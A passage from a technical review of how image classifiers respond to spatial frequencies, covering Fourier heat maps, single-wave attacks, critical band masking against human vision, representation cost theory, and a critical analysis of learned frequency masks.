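where v sets the norm of the added wave and r is +1 or −1 at random. Changing the sign swaps the wave's bright and dark stripes. Yin and colleagues disturbed each colour channel independently, recorded the share of disturbed images that the network labelled wrongly, and coloured the point (i, j) by that error rate. They then moved to the next frequency. The finished picture is the network's Fourier heat map.

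For CIFAR-10 they set v to 4 and used 1,000 random test images. A channel has 1,024 pixels, so the root-mean-square change is 4/32 = 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 32 of the 256 brightness levels. This change is plainly visible, unlike a typical adversarial perturbation. For ImageNet they set v to 15.7, a root-mean-square change of about 18 brightness levels, and used the whole validation set. Their ImageNet maps show only the central 63 by 63 positions, which cover frequencies up to 31 cycles per image along each axis, out of a possible 112.

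On these maps, networks with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, attribute this to training, which rewards using any pattern that predicts the label. To show how much the high frequencies can predict, they trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered images. Accuracy exceeded 50% on high-pass images whose content people can hardly see, and 30% on low-pass images that look like blobs of colour. Fine detail therefore carries a great deal of information about class, at least on ImageNet, when training and test images are filtered the same way, unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

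### How training changes the map

Gaussian data augmentation adds random noise to every pixel of the training images. Yin and colleagues chose the noise's standard deviation at random for each batch, up to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, both Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training made networks far more robust to noise at higher frequencies and slightly less robust to noise at the lowest ones. Gaussian augmentation had the same effect on ImageNet.

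A test with whole bands gave the same result. Yin and colleagues filtered random noise with a low-pass or high-pass mask and rescaled the result to a norm of 8, so that narrow and wide bands had equal amounts of noise. When the noise was confined to the central 3 by 3 block of frequencies, the network with standard training had less than half the error rate of the other two. The other two did much better than the standard network on high-frequency noise.

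This pattern helps to predict which everyday degradations a network will tolerate. The CIFAR-10-C benchmark applies 15 common corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severities. The table gives Yin and colleagues' accuracies on some of these corruptions, averaged over the severities. The last column is for a network that they trained and tested on images filtered with a low-pass mask, which kept a central square of 15 by 15 frequencies.

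| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | Low-pass mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% | 92.35% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% | 74.47% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 79.07% | 82.13% | 89.29% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.46% | 80.17% | 87.70% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% | 81.91% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% | 69.17% |

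Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel has equal power at every frequency, so relative to a photograph's own spectrum it mostly disturbs high frequencies. Blur removes high frequencies, which has little effect on a network that hardly uses them. Fog and altered contrast mainly change low frequencies, and both kinds of special training worsened performance on these two corruptions.

The low-pass mask directly imitates a preference for low frequencies. It produced the same losses on fog and contrast and even larger gains on blur, but it helped much less against noise. The mask keeps 225 of 1,024 coefficients, so it removes about 78% of the power of pixel-by-pixel noise, yet accuracy on shot noise rose by only 7 points, compared with 25 with Gaussian augmentation. Networks trained on noise must therefore learn to do more than ignore high frequencies. Presumably they also learn to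 tolerate noise in the frequencies they still use.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how one averages the results. Adversarial training raised mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 77% to 81%, but it worsened the benchmark's other summary score, the mean corruption error, from 100 to 108. That score divides the error on each corruption by the standard network's error before averaging, so a loss on fog, where the standard network was wrong only 10% of the time, counts for more than an equal gain on noise.

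Yin and colleagues also tried AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that its developers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. They left out the brightness and contrast transformations because the benchmark tests those. Mean accuracy rose to 86%, and the mean corruption error fell to 64, but their heat maps showed that AutoAugment made a network worse at some frequencies. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) also attributes gains in overall robustness to varied augmentations with low-, middle- and high-frequency effects.

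### When the map gives the wrong forecast

Training on low-frequency noise can make networks less accurate on fog, although it should help if low-frequency fragility is what makes fog difficult. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly the fog corruption disturbs each frequency on average, and trained networks on random "fog noise" with the same strengths. The networks became more robust to low-frequency waves on the heat map, but their accuracy on actual fog fell from 96.06% to 90.90% at the mildest severity and from 74.29% to 46.26% at the harshest.

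Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because so much of a photograph's content is at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also treats robustness to fog, haze and contrast as less straightforward, and points out that such noise destroys the statistics of natural images. Phase is another likely reason, since fog noise matches the average amplitudes of fog but not the way fog's waves line up. A heat map measures each wave separately, so it can't show how a network will respond to many waves combined in a particular arrangement.

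I would therefore trust the map's forecasts for noise and blur more than for fog.

### Attacks made of a single wave

A strong enough wave can serve as an attack. Yin and colleagues found that some single waves with a norm of 24 cut ImageNet accuracy below 10% while leaving the pictures recognisable to people. Tsuzuku and Sato had already explained why convolutional networks might have this weakness in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018).

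A convolution applies the same kernel at every position, so it turns a pure wave into the same wave, stronger or weaker and perhaps shifted, apart from effects at the image's border. A stack of convolutions therefore multiplies the wave's strength by one factor per layer. If three layers each double one wave and leave an equally strong wave unchanged, the first comes out eight times as strong as the second. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that in a stack of convolutions with no non-linear steps, single waves disturb the output most for their size. If some layers shrink the image, the most disturbing input can be a combination of a few waves.

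Real networks have non-linear steps, so the proof only suggests where to look. Tsuzuku and Sato measured the fool ratio, the percentage of images whose predicted label changes. On ImageNet, they used a wave of one frequency for all images and all four networks. With no pixel changing by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels, the wave changed 35% to 50% of the labels, depending on the network, while random noise within the same limit changed 8% to 12%. At 20 levels, the wave changed 62% to 76%. Perturbations from other researchers changed more labels at 10 levels, 46% to 65%, but they were computed with access to training data and a trained network, while the wave required only the labels that the network returned.

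Two comparisons suggest that the weakness comes at least partly from convolution itself. Changing one pixel by the full brightness range fooled almost no network, although on CIFAR-10 that change has about the same norm as the wave. Multilayer perceptrons, which connect every pixel to every unit instead of sliding a kernel, mostly lacked the sensitive spots that convolutional networks had. Small kernels also explain why the sensitive spots form smooth patches on the map, because a kernel three pixels wide can't respond very differently to neighbouring frequencies.

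On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato found that networks were sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to high ones. This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, but the two papers cover different frequency ranges. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet map stops at 31 cycles per image along each axis, and most of what Tsuzuku and Sato call high frequency lies beyond that.

### Critical band masking

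A heat map describes a network but doesn't show how people compare, and testing a person on each of a thousand waves separately would take too long. Perception researchers use a coarser method called critical band masking, which Fletcher first developed for hearing. They add noise to one frequency band at a time and measure how much it takes to prevent recognition. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) gave the same test to 14 people and 76 trained networks in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

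The task was to sort 1,100 ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Subramanian and colleagues converted the images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 20%, mainly so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, confined to one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide, so its upper limit was twice its lower limit, and the band centres ran from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image in one-octave steps.

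The noise had the same power in every band. A photograph that follows the 1/f² law also has about the same power in every octave, so the noise in each band is roughly proportional to the photograph's own power there. This makes the test a fairer comparison of low and high frequencies than adding single waves of equal norm.

For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the threshold, the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%. They converted thresholds to a sensitivity scale from 0, where even the strongest noise did not suffice, to 4, where the weakest did. Then they fitted a bell curve,

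$$f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

with x numbering the bands from 0 to 6. The curve is the observer's channel. Its centre is $1.75\times2^{\mu}$ cycles per image, and its bandwidth, the full width at half its height, is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ octaves. A third property, peak noise sensitivity, is $2^{A-4}$.

For the averaged human data, the fit gave A = 4.00, μ = 4.50 and σ = 0.42, which corresponds to a channel centred at 39.6 cycles per image and 1.00 octave wide. Earlier experiments had found channels of similar width for recognising letters and striped patterns. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves. Subramanian and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the human width, although their widest network is nearly six times as wide. Noise at frequencies well above or below the human channel therefore made networks fail but had little effect on people.

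The networks' channels are wider than the average human channel on all the figures below, but the exact widths are less certain. Across the seven tested bands, the height of the human curve is about 2 at 28 and 56 cycles and almost zero at the other five. A taller, narrower curve would pass through the same points, so bands an octave wide can't determine the width of such a narrow channel. Separate fits to each person gave an average width of 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54. With only five noise levels, many networks had identical curves, including the 50-layer and 101-layer ResNets. For one vision transformer, ViT-B, the supplement's parameters imply a width of 3.5 octaves, while the main text gives 2.30.

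The human channel is also hard to reconcile with Wolff and colleagues' finding that blur makes a model's mistakes more like people's. Their strongest blur leaves about 2% of the amplitude at 40 cycles per image, the centre of the human channel. If people depend on that band, removing it should not make a model's mistakes more like theirs. One possible explanation is that adding noise to a band and deleting it need not have the same effect, and Subramanian and colleagues note that the two tests give different results for people.

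### Channel width, shape bias and robustness

Subramanian and colleagues next asked whether the channel could explain two known differences between people and networks. One is shape bias, the preference for shape over texture. People score 0.99, while most of the networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias between networks, and adding centre and peak sensitivity raised this to 51%.

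The other difference is adversarial robustness, measured as accuracy under a 32-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. Across all networks, channel width did not predict robustness. Among adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which differed only in the strength of that training, the three channel properties explained 66% of the variance in robustness. Stronger adversarial training made these networks more robust and their channels wider, which is the opposite of what the human comparison suggests.

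The 66% figure calls for caution, partly because the sample is small. The series has ten training strengths, including zero, and the supplement lists the networks trained at the three highest strengths among those that failed to reach 50% accuracy even without noise. Three predictors unrelated to robustness would explain a third of the variance on average in a sample of ten, and half in a sample of seven, the number left if those three networks were excluded. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test with a more usual attack, of 20 steps and 4 brightness levels, the link with bandwidth among these networks disappeared. They attribute this to the weakness of the new attack, which even lightly trained networks resisted. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for the relationship comes from one unusually strong attack.

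The widening fits only partly with Yin and colleagues' heat maps. In both studies, adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to noise at some frequencies. The heat maps show this new weakness at the lowest frequencies, along with a large gain in robustness at high ones, whereas a symmetrical bell curve has to widen in both directions. The images also differ in contrast, and a given amount of noise does more damage when contrast is low.

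Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, but say their correlations cannot show whether it would. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) have since tried steering networks towards the human channel in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. This did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it.

### Sensitivity and the spectrum of the training data

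Convolution explains why single waves are effective, but not which ones are most effective. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) argue in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* that networks become most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in their training images.

Their argument begins with a network that has one linear layer and trains with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Suppose that different frequencies vary independently across the training images, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10. Write $\tau_f$ for the variance at frequency f and λ for the strength of the penalty. The weight that the network gives to that frequency is then

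$$\hat v_f\approx\frac{\tau_f}{\tau_f+\lambda}\,\hat v_f^{\,\mathrm{LS}},$$

where $\hat v_f^{\,\mathrm{LS}}$ is the weight it would have without a penalty. With λ = 1, a frequency with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. A large weight at a low-variance frequency costs as much as one elsewhere but does less to reduce the training error. Since the variance of photographs is concentrated at low frequencies, the penalty mostly suppresses the high ones.

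The formula also accounts for the effect of Gaussian augmentation in this simple model. Noise of variance s² at every frequency adds s² to the variance of the inputs but is unrelated to the labels, so the fraction becomes $\tau_f/(\tau_f+s^2+\lambda)$. Training on noise thus acts like a stronger penalty and suppresses high frequencies most, in line with Yin and colleagues' maps. Sensitivity therefore can't simply follow the total power of the training inputs, since noise raises that power at high frequencies but makes the network less sensitive there, because the added power doesn't help predict the labels.

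For a linear convolutional network with L layers, Godfrey and colleagues showed that penalising the separate layers is equivalent to penalising the whole network's weights in another way. In the simplest case, with one channel and one output, the penalty is

$$\lambda L\sum_f|\hat v_f|^{2/L}.$$

As L grows, this favours a few large weights over many small ones. Godfrey and colleagues therefore predicted that sensitivity would follow the training spectrum, and that greater depth and stronger weight decay would make the match closer.

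The experiments tested whether the architecture alone determines a network's sensitivity to each frequency. If it did, changing the training data should have made little difference. The training data came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and included both the original images and versions without a central block of low frequencies, up to 8 cycles per image in each direction. The experiments measured sensitivity by how steeply the output changes under an infinitesimal change at each frequency, not by adding noise of a set strength.

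The results for CIFAR-10 mostly supported the first prediction. VGG networks trained on ordinary images were less sensitive at higher frequencies, while those trained on filtered images had U-shaped sensitivity curves with a minimum near the cut-off. In a family of simple non-linear networks with kernels as large as the image, greater depth and stronger weight decay both brought sensitivity closer to the training spectrum. Filtering had a weaker effect on ImageNette, where the removed block contained under 1% of the coefficients. The effect grew when Godfrey and colleagues removed a quarter of them.

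But the U shape is a problem for the theory, because networks stayed sensitive to the lowest frequencies even though the filtered training images did not vary there. Godfrey and colleagues checked whether this sensitivity was left over from the random initial weights. In many cases the untrained networks were less sensitive at those frequencies than the trained ones, so the initial weights do not explain it. They suspect the cause is non-linear steps, small kernels and pooling, which the theory leaves out.

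ResNets fit this pattern less well. Their sensitivity changed with the training data, but depth showed no clear trend, and stronger weight decay shifted sensitivity towards high frequencies. Networks trained with a contrastive objective, which spreads the representations of different images apart, became more sensitive as frequency rose, even though most of the variance in their synthetic training images was at low frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that such a network has to amplify weak frequencies to spread its outputs evenly.

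These exceptions matter for the heat maps because Yin and colleagues used ResNets. A linear network that followed the training spectrum would change its output most in response to low-frequency waves, but Yin and colleagues found the fewest errors at low frequencies. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement, since a network whose output responds steeply to a tiny change may still give the right label after a large one. The training data clearly influence which frequencies a network is sensitive to, but the theory does not yet predict the heat map of an ordinary ResNet.

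### Transformers and image-text models

Recent work has applied the heat map to vision transformers that learn without labels. *FastDINOv2* (2025) compares DINOv2, a widely used model of this kind, with a version that trains on coarse image content first. The new version made fewer errors on average and over much of the frequency plane, with a large improvement in the low-to-middle range. As with AutoAugment, it did worse at some frequencies despite the better average, in this case when the added waves were in part of the middle-to-high range.

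Adversarial training seems to have a similar effect in image-text models and in Yin and colleagues' convolutional networks. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares the image-text model CLIP before and after further training on adversarial images, and finds that its first layer came to amplify low frequencies and suppress high ones. This evidence comes from the layer's weights, so it shows which frequencies reach the rest of the model, but not how many labels noise in a given band would change.

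For models that read a question along with an image, *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* offers a way to predict how much the answers will change when the image changes, using only the frequencies in the model's attention pattern. Adding equal noise to each band in turn, under several prompts, would test that prediction directly.

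## Learning which frequencies a trained network needs

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the frequencies to test. Tests with discs, rings or single waves can fail to show which frequencies a network relies on if those frequencies form another shape, such as a few scattered points or a band that is wide in one direction and narrow in another.

Karantzas and colleagues learn the mask by optimisation, adjusting each entry separately to make the mask as small as possible while keeping a frozen network's loss nearly the same. The entries that stay large should then mark the frequencies the network needs.

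Looking at the network's kernels would not give the same information, because non-linear steps create frequencies that the input did not contain. Karantzas and colleagues illustrate this by squaring a sum of two waves:

$$\bigl(\cos w_1t+\cos w_2t\bigr)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2w_1t+\tfrac12\cos 2w_2t+\cos(w_1+w_2)t+\cos(w_1-w_2)t.$$

If a layer squares an input that has waves of 3 and 5 cycles, its output has waves of 2, 6, 8 and 10 cycles and a constant. A kernel in a later layer that responds to 8 cycles may therefore be responding to the waves of 3 and 5 cycles in the image. Each entry of an input mask, by contrast, corresponds to one frequency in the image.

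An earlier paper, *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020), learned spectral masks in several layers while training the network's weights. It updated both using backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each adjustable number affects the loss. The masks helped shape the network and were meant to suppress background and noise. Karantzas and colleagues apply their masks to a network that has already been trained, and use them only to describe it.

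### The objective

Karantzas and colleagues first train a network Φ to classify images and then freeze its weights. They place a mask layer in front of it, so that each image x reaches the network as the filtered image $\bar x$, and look for the mask that minimises

$$\sum_{x\in\mathcal X_V}\exp\bigl(D(x)^2\bigr)+\lambda\|M\|_1,\qquad D(x)=\mathcal L(\Phi(\bar x),y)-\mathcal L(\Phi(x),y).$$

The sum runs over the validation images $\mathcal X_V$, which the network did not train on. The correct label is y, and $\mathcal L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. The last term, ‖M‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the mask's entries, and λ sets how heavily this sum is penalised.

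For each image, D is the change in the loss that the mask causes. If masking lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.81, D is about 0.105. Because the formula squares D, it penalises a fall in the loss as much as an equal rise, and a mask that makes the network more accurate has no advantage. The aim is to leave performance as it was, including poor performance on images that the network gets wrong. Karantzas and colleagues describe the mask as a symmetry operation, a change to the input that leaves the loss the same. But the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so on a misclassified image the network could switch from one wrong answer to another without changing the loss.

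The exponential penalises large changes far more heavily than small ones. Its value is 1 when D is 0, 1.01 when D is 0.1, 2.7 when D is 1 and 55 when D is 2. A single image with D = 2 raises the sum by more than a change of 0.1 on all 1,934 validation images would. If masking cut the probability of a correct label from 0.99 to 0.01, D would be 4.6 and the term for that image would be about 1.5 billion. The procedure therefore can't shrink the mask by greatly changing the network's confident answers on a few images.

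Without the penalty, a mask with every entry equal to 1 would be optimal. *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain* (2024), which learns frequency masks for networks that read recordings of the brain's electrical activity, warns that such a mask preserves the predictions perfectly but reveals nothing. In Karantzas and colleagues' objective, any positive λ rules it out. When every entry is 1, D is zero for every image and the exponential term is at its minimum, so a very small cut to the mask hardly changes that term but lowers the penalty in direct proportion. The best mask is therefore always smaller than the all-ones mask, and shrinking it always changes the loss slightly, except at frequencies that have no effect.

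Karantzas and colleagues learn the mask on validation images because they want the smallest set of frequencies that preserves the network's ability to generalise. A mask learned on training images could include the frequencies of memorised details that help the network succeed on those images. This reasoning is sound, but a mask learned on validation images doesn't by itself separate the frequencies behind generalisation from those behind memorisation. That would require learning a second mask on the training images and comparing the two, and Karantzas and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

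### One image and two frequencies

A small example shows how the two terms interact. Suppose there is one image and the mask has two entries, $m_1$ and $m_2$, which both start at 1. The network needs the first frequency, and the loss rises in proportion as its weight falls, so D = 1 − m₁. The second frequency has no effect. With λ = 0.2, the quantity to minimise is

$$J=e^{(1-m_1)^2}+0.2\,\bigl(|m_1|+|m_2|\bigr).$$

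Since $m_2$ appears only in the penalty, its best value is 0. For $m_1$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2(1-m_1)\,e^{(1-m_1)^2}=0.2,$$

and so 1 − m₁ ≈ 0.099 and m₁ ≈ 0.90. The total falls from 1.40 with both weights at 1 to about 1.19. The penalty has thus removed the useless frequency, but it has also shrunk the essential one by a tenth. A weight of 0.90 in a learned mask doesn't mean that the network makes only 90% use of that frequency.

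The example also shows why the penalty uses absolute values. Suppose the second frequency has a slight effect, so that D = (1 − m₁) + 0.05(1 − m₂). At the best mask, raising $m_1$ reduces the exponential term at a rate of 0.2, which exactly balances the increase in the penalty. Raising $m_2$ reduces the exponential term at only a twentieth of that rate, 0.01, but still increases the penalty at a rate of 0.2, so $m_2$ stays at exactly 0. If the penalty were the sum of the squared weights, its rate of increase would fall to 0 as a weight approached 0, and $m_2$ would settle at a twentieth of $m_1$. A mask learned that way would contain many small values and few zeros.

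If the second frequency matters almost as much as the first, with D = (1 − m₁) + 0.8(1 − m₂), the same comparison still favours $m_1$, because raising $m_2$ removes 0.16 from the loss but adds 0.2. The best solution sets $m_2$ to 0 and raises $m_1$ to about 1.70, so that the first frequency makes up for the missing second. Someone reading this mask would conclude that the network does not use a frequency that has 80% of the effect of the most important one.

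A real network would not respond so simply to an amplified wave, but the published formula allows any real number as a mask entry, so it does not rule out such solutions. It also allows negative entries, which swap a wave's bright and dark stripes. Restricting entries to values from 0 to 1 solves the problem in this example, with $m_1$ stopping at 1 and $m_2$ settling at about 0.85.

Even with limits, the learned mask isn't unique when frequencies are redundant. If either of two frequencies is enough to keep the loss unchanged, the penalty depends only on the sum of their weights. Masks of (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) are then equally good, and the starting values and details of the optimisation determine which one is learned. A zero entry therefore shows that the network can do without that frequency when it has the others in the mask, but the network may still use it when given the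 complete image.

### What the weights measure

Changing a mask entry rescales one wave in the image. The effect on the loss is roughly the network's sensitivity to that wave multiplied by the wave's amplitude in the image. If the amplitudes in a photograph fall as 1/f, the network must be 16 times as sensitive, per unit of amplitude, to a wave at 64 cycles per image as to one at 4 cycles per image for the mask to give both the same weight.

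Yin and colleagues' heat maps don't account for how strong each frequency is in photographs, because they were made by adding waves of equal norm at every frequency. A network can therefore make many errors when high-frequency waves are added, yet have a learned mask with little weight at those frequencies. Both results would be correct, because the heat map shows the effect of adding a strong high-frequency wave, while the learned mask reflects how much the network gets from the waves already in photographs.

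The number of images matters too, since the formula sums the exponential term over all images but adds the penalty only once. Suppose that removing one frequency alone would raise the loss by c. With one image and λ = 0.2, that frequency keeps some weight only if c is above about 0.30. With 1,934 images like this, it keeps some weight whenever c is above 0.007. Taken literally, the formula therefore gives a much less sparse mask for a whole dataset than for one image at the same λ. Averaging the exponential term over the images instead of summing it would restore the threshold of about 0.30.

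Karantzas and colleagues chose λ by grid search, trying a range of values. They used 0.2 for masks learned from the whole validation set and 0.07 for masks learned from single images, but they do not state what the search was meant to optimise. A higher λ gives a smaller mask and disturbs the loss more, so the set of frequencies identified as essential depends on the λ chosen.

### Real images and paired coefficients

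A mask keeps every image real-valued only if its weights at (u, v) and (−u, −v) are equal. Karantzas and colleagues' formula does not require this, and it does not include a step that discards the imaginary part. This affects how one should read their pictures of masks.

If the mask layer keeps only the real part, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on such a pair produce the same filtered image and the same penalty as weights of 1 and 0. An asymmetrical mask could therefore suggest a difference between opposite directions where there is none. However, the two weights have the same influence on the loss, so they stay equal if they start at the same value and training changes them by equal steps. If they start at different random values, they may end up different.

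A follow-up study, *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (2023), makes this step explicit by feeding the network the real part of the inverse transform. It also limits the mask's entries to between 0 and 1. Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) later published the study at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks.

The follow-up also changes the objective. It replaces the exponential term with the cross-entropy loss on the masked image and keeps the penalty on absolute values. The goal is now to make the loss small rather than hold it constant, which favours a mask that helps the network answer correctly. The limits on the entries become essential, because without them the procedure could lower the loss further by amplifying useful waves.

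In the first two-frequency example, the new objective is $(1 - m_1) + 0.2(m_1 + m_2)$, plus a constant. Raising $m_1$ always lowers the first term more than it raises the second, so $m_1$ ends at 1 instead of 0.90. The second weight still ends at 0. With the 80% frequency, both weights end at 1. The new objective therefore avoids two distortions of the original, at least when the loss changes in proportion to the weights. But it has a slightly different aim, which is to find frequencies that let the network give the right answer rather than frequencies that reproduce its performance, good or bad.

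### Five networks and their masks

Karantzas and colleagues used 6,644 photographs from five ImageNet classes, 4,710 for training and 1,934 for validation. They converted the images to greyscale, although the method works with any number of channels, and subtracted the training set's mean. They link to ImageNette for their data, so the five classes probably come from that ten-class set, which Godfrey and colleagues also used.

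The main network was VGG11, a convolutional network with 11 layers of weights. They trained five copies for up to 50 epochs each, with the same optimiser settings but different training images:

- The first copy saw ordinary photographs.
- For the second, they used adversarial images from projected gradient descent.
- The third saw photographs at random scales, from half to one and a half times the original size.
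- For the fourth, they shifted the photographs by up to 40% of the image's width and height.
- For the fifth, they rotated the photographs by random angles up to 180 degrees.

They then learned one mask for each network from the whole validation set. The table gives each network's accuracy with and without its mask, and the direction in which its mask differed from the ordinary network's.

| Training | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask | Change in the mask |
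|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.56% | 89.20% | (baseline) |
| Adversarial | 79.62% | 78.97% | towards low frequencies |
| Random scales | 86.62% | 86.72% | towards low frequencies |
| Random shifts | 85.86% | 85.35% | mixed at low and middle frequencies |
| Random rotations | 68.47% | 68.17% | towards high frequencies |

No mask changed accuracy by more than 0.65 percentage points, or about 13 of the 1,934 images. The masks passed the retention test because the frequencies they kept were enough for the networks to perform as before. Jo and Bengio's fixed low-pass mask had lowered an ordinary network's accuracy far more.

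The comparison with fixed masks needs care because Karantzas and colleagues fitted each mask to one network specifically to preserve its loss. Stable accuracy is impressive only if the mask removes a lot, and they do not report what share of the entries in these five masks is zero or close to it. They report a deletion test only for masks learned from single images, so the evidence for the dataset masks shows which frequencies are sufficient but not which are necessary.

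### How training moves the mask

To compare two masks, Karantzas and colleagues divided the frequency plane into rings, which group frequencies by distance from the centre, and into sectors, which group them by direction. In the preprint, Karantzas and colleagues define the energy difference for a region as

$$\|M_i\|_2-\|M_N\|_2,$$

where $M_N$ is the ordinary network's mask, $M_i$ is the mask of a network with special training, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in that region. A positive value means that the special training increased the mask's weight there.

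The adversarially trained network had more weight at low frequencies and less at high ones. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding, from a different kind of test, that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise. Karantzas and colleagues add that the change was uneven across directions, so a description by radius alone, such as "a low-frequency bias", is incomplete. Tests with discs and rings can't detect this unevenness because such masks treat all directions alike.

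Of the three common augmentations, only random scaling moved the mask towards low frequencies. One possible reason is that resizing an object multiplies all its frequencies by the same factor. At scales between 0.5 and 1.5, a pattern that normally has 3 cycles per image ranges from 2 to 6, while one with 30 cycles ranges from 20 to 60. Fine patterns spread over many more coefficients than coarse ones, so no single high-frequency coefficient remains a reliable sign of the class.

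Rotation produced the opposite change, which Karantzas and colleagues call a high-frequency bias in their results and a "mid-high" one in their introduction. Rotating an image moves its Fourier coefficients around the centre of the spectrum without changing their distance from it, so it doesn't shift the image's power from low to high frequencies. The change must come from what the network learned. Perhaps the broad layout of a photograph, such as sky above ground, becomes a poor clue when the picture may be upside down, while texture remains useful at any angle. Karantzas and colleagues did not test this explanation.

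The results for scaling and rotation are evidence against a general rule that augmentation makes networks favour low frequencies. Karantzas and colleagues do not report accuracy under adversarial attack for the networks trained on scaled, shifted or rotated images, so it is unknown whether the shift towards low frequencies from random scaling also made networks more robust to such attacks.

Comparing the size of changes between rings is also risky, because the measure of energy depends on how many entries a ring contains. In a ring of n entries that all have weight a, the norm is a√n, so raising every weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the norm by 1 in a ring of 100 entries and by 10 in a ring of 10,000. If the rings have equal width, the outer ones contain more entries, and the same change in weight would look larger at high frequencies. This does not undermine the low-frequency shifts, which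 the measure would understate, but part of the apparent size of the high-frequency shift after rotation could come from the number of entries.

The five networks also differ in accuracy, which complicates the comparison. The ordinary network got about 200 validation images wrong, and the rotation network about 610. The objective keeps the loss constant on these images too, so nearly a third of the terms used to learn the rotation mask come from images the network misclassified. Masks learned only from images that all five networks label correctly would show whether the high-frequency shift depends on these errors.

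### The argument about shifted images

Karantzas and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why training on shifted images should favour low frequencies. They take a one-layer network with output σ⟨w, x⟩, where σ is a non-linear function and ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the pixels in image x, each multiplied by its weight in w. Transforming the image has the same effect on the output as applying a matching transformation to the weights, so a training loss averaged over a group of image transformations is the same for a set of weights and for its transformed versions.

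Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Karantzas and colleagues therefore argue that the frequencies in the gradient affect the frequencies in the weights, and that these determine which image frequencies the network analyses, and hence the mask. If shifting the images weakens the high frequencies of the loss, the mask should move towards low frequencies.

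They work this out in one dimension, with a single weight w and a shift that turns w into w − t. Write $q(w)$ for the loss without shifts, averaged over the images, as a function of the weight. Averaging over all values of t between −a and a as well gives a loss whose Fourier transform is

$$\mathcal F(\mathcal L)(\gamma)=\operatorname{sinc}(2\pi\gamma a)\,\mathcal F(q)(\gamma),$$

with sinc z = (sin z)/z. This function is 1 at zero and shrinks, with ripples, as γ grows. The averaging therefore weakens high values of γ, and if the range of shifts is unlimited, only γ = 0 remains.

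The calculation is correct, but γ measures how quickly the loss rises and falls as the value of the weight changes, which is not a spatial frequency. With t = 0.2, the shift turns a weight of 0.7 into one of 0.5. Shifting a photograph instead moves each brightness value to another pixel without changing it. An image with one pixel has no other pixel to receive the value, so the one-dimensional example contains no spatial frequencies except zero.

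The result thus describes a smoother loss curve, not a smoother image. If shifts are unlimited, so that the loss is the same for w and w − t for every t, then the loss is the same for every weight. Its slope is zero everywhere, and the network can't learn. The first section described the same confusion between the frequencies of an image and those of a function, but here the function is the loss and its input is a weight.

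An argument about real shifts has to follow the image's own coefficients. Take a row of N pixels and move it by s pixels, with pixels that leave at one end returning at the other. The coefficient at frequency k changes from X(k) to

$$X(k)\,e^{-2\pi iks/N}.$$

Shifting an image leaves the amplitude of each wave unchanged but changes its phase in proportion to its frequency k. In a row of 224 pixels, a shift of 4 pixels moves a wave of 2 cycles by one twenty-eighth of its wavelength and a wave of 28 cycles by half its wavelength, which swaps the second wave's bright and dark stripes.

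Averaging over shifts from −a to a pixels multiplies X(k) by about sinc(2πka/N), the same function as before but now of a real spatial frequency. With shifts of up to 40% of the width, as in the experiment, the factor is 0.23 at 1 cycle, −0.19 at 2 cycles and 0.13 at 3 cycles. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its average output over the shifts equals its output for the average shifted photograph, which is little more than a uniform grey. High frequencies contribute almost nothing consistent to its answer, so the conclusion about low frequencies holds for this very simple classifier.

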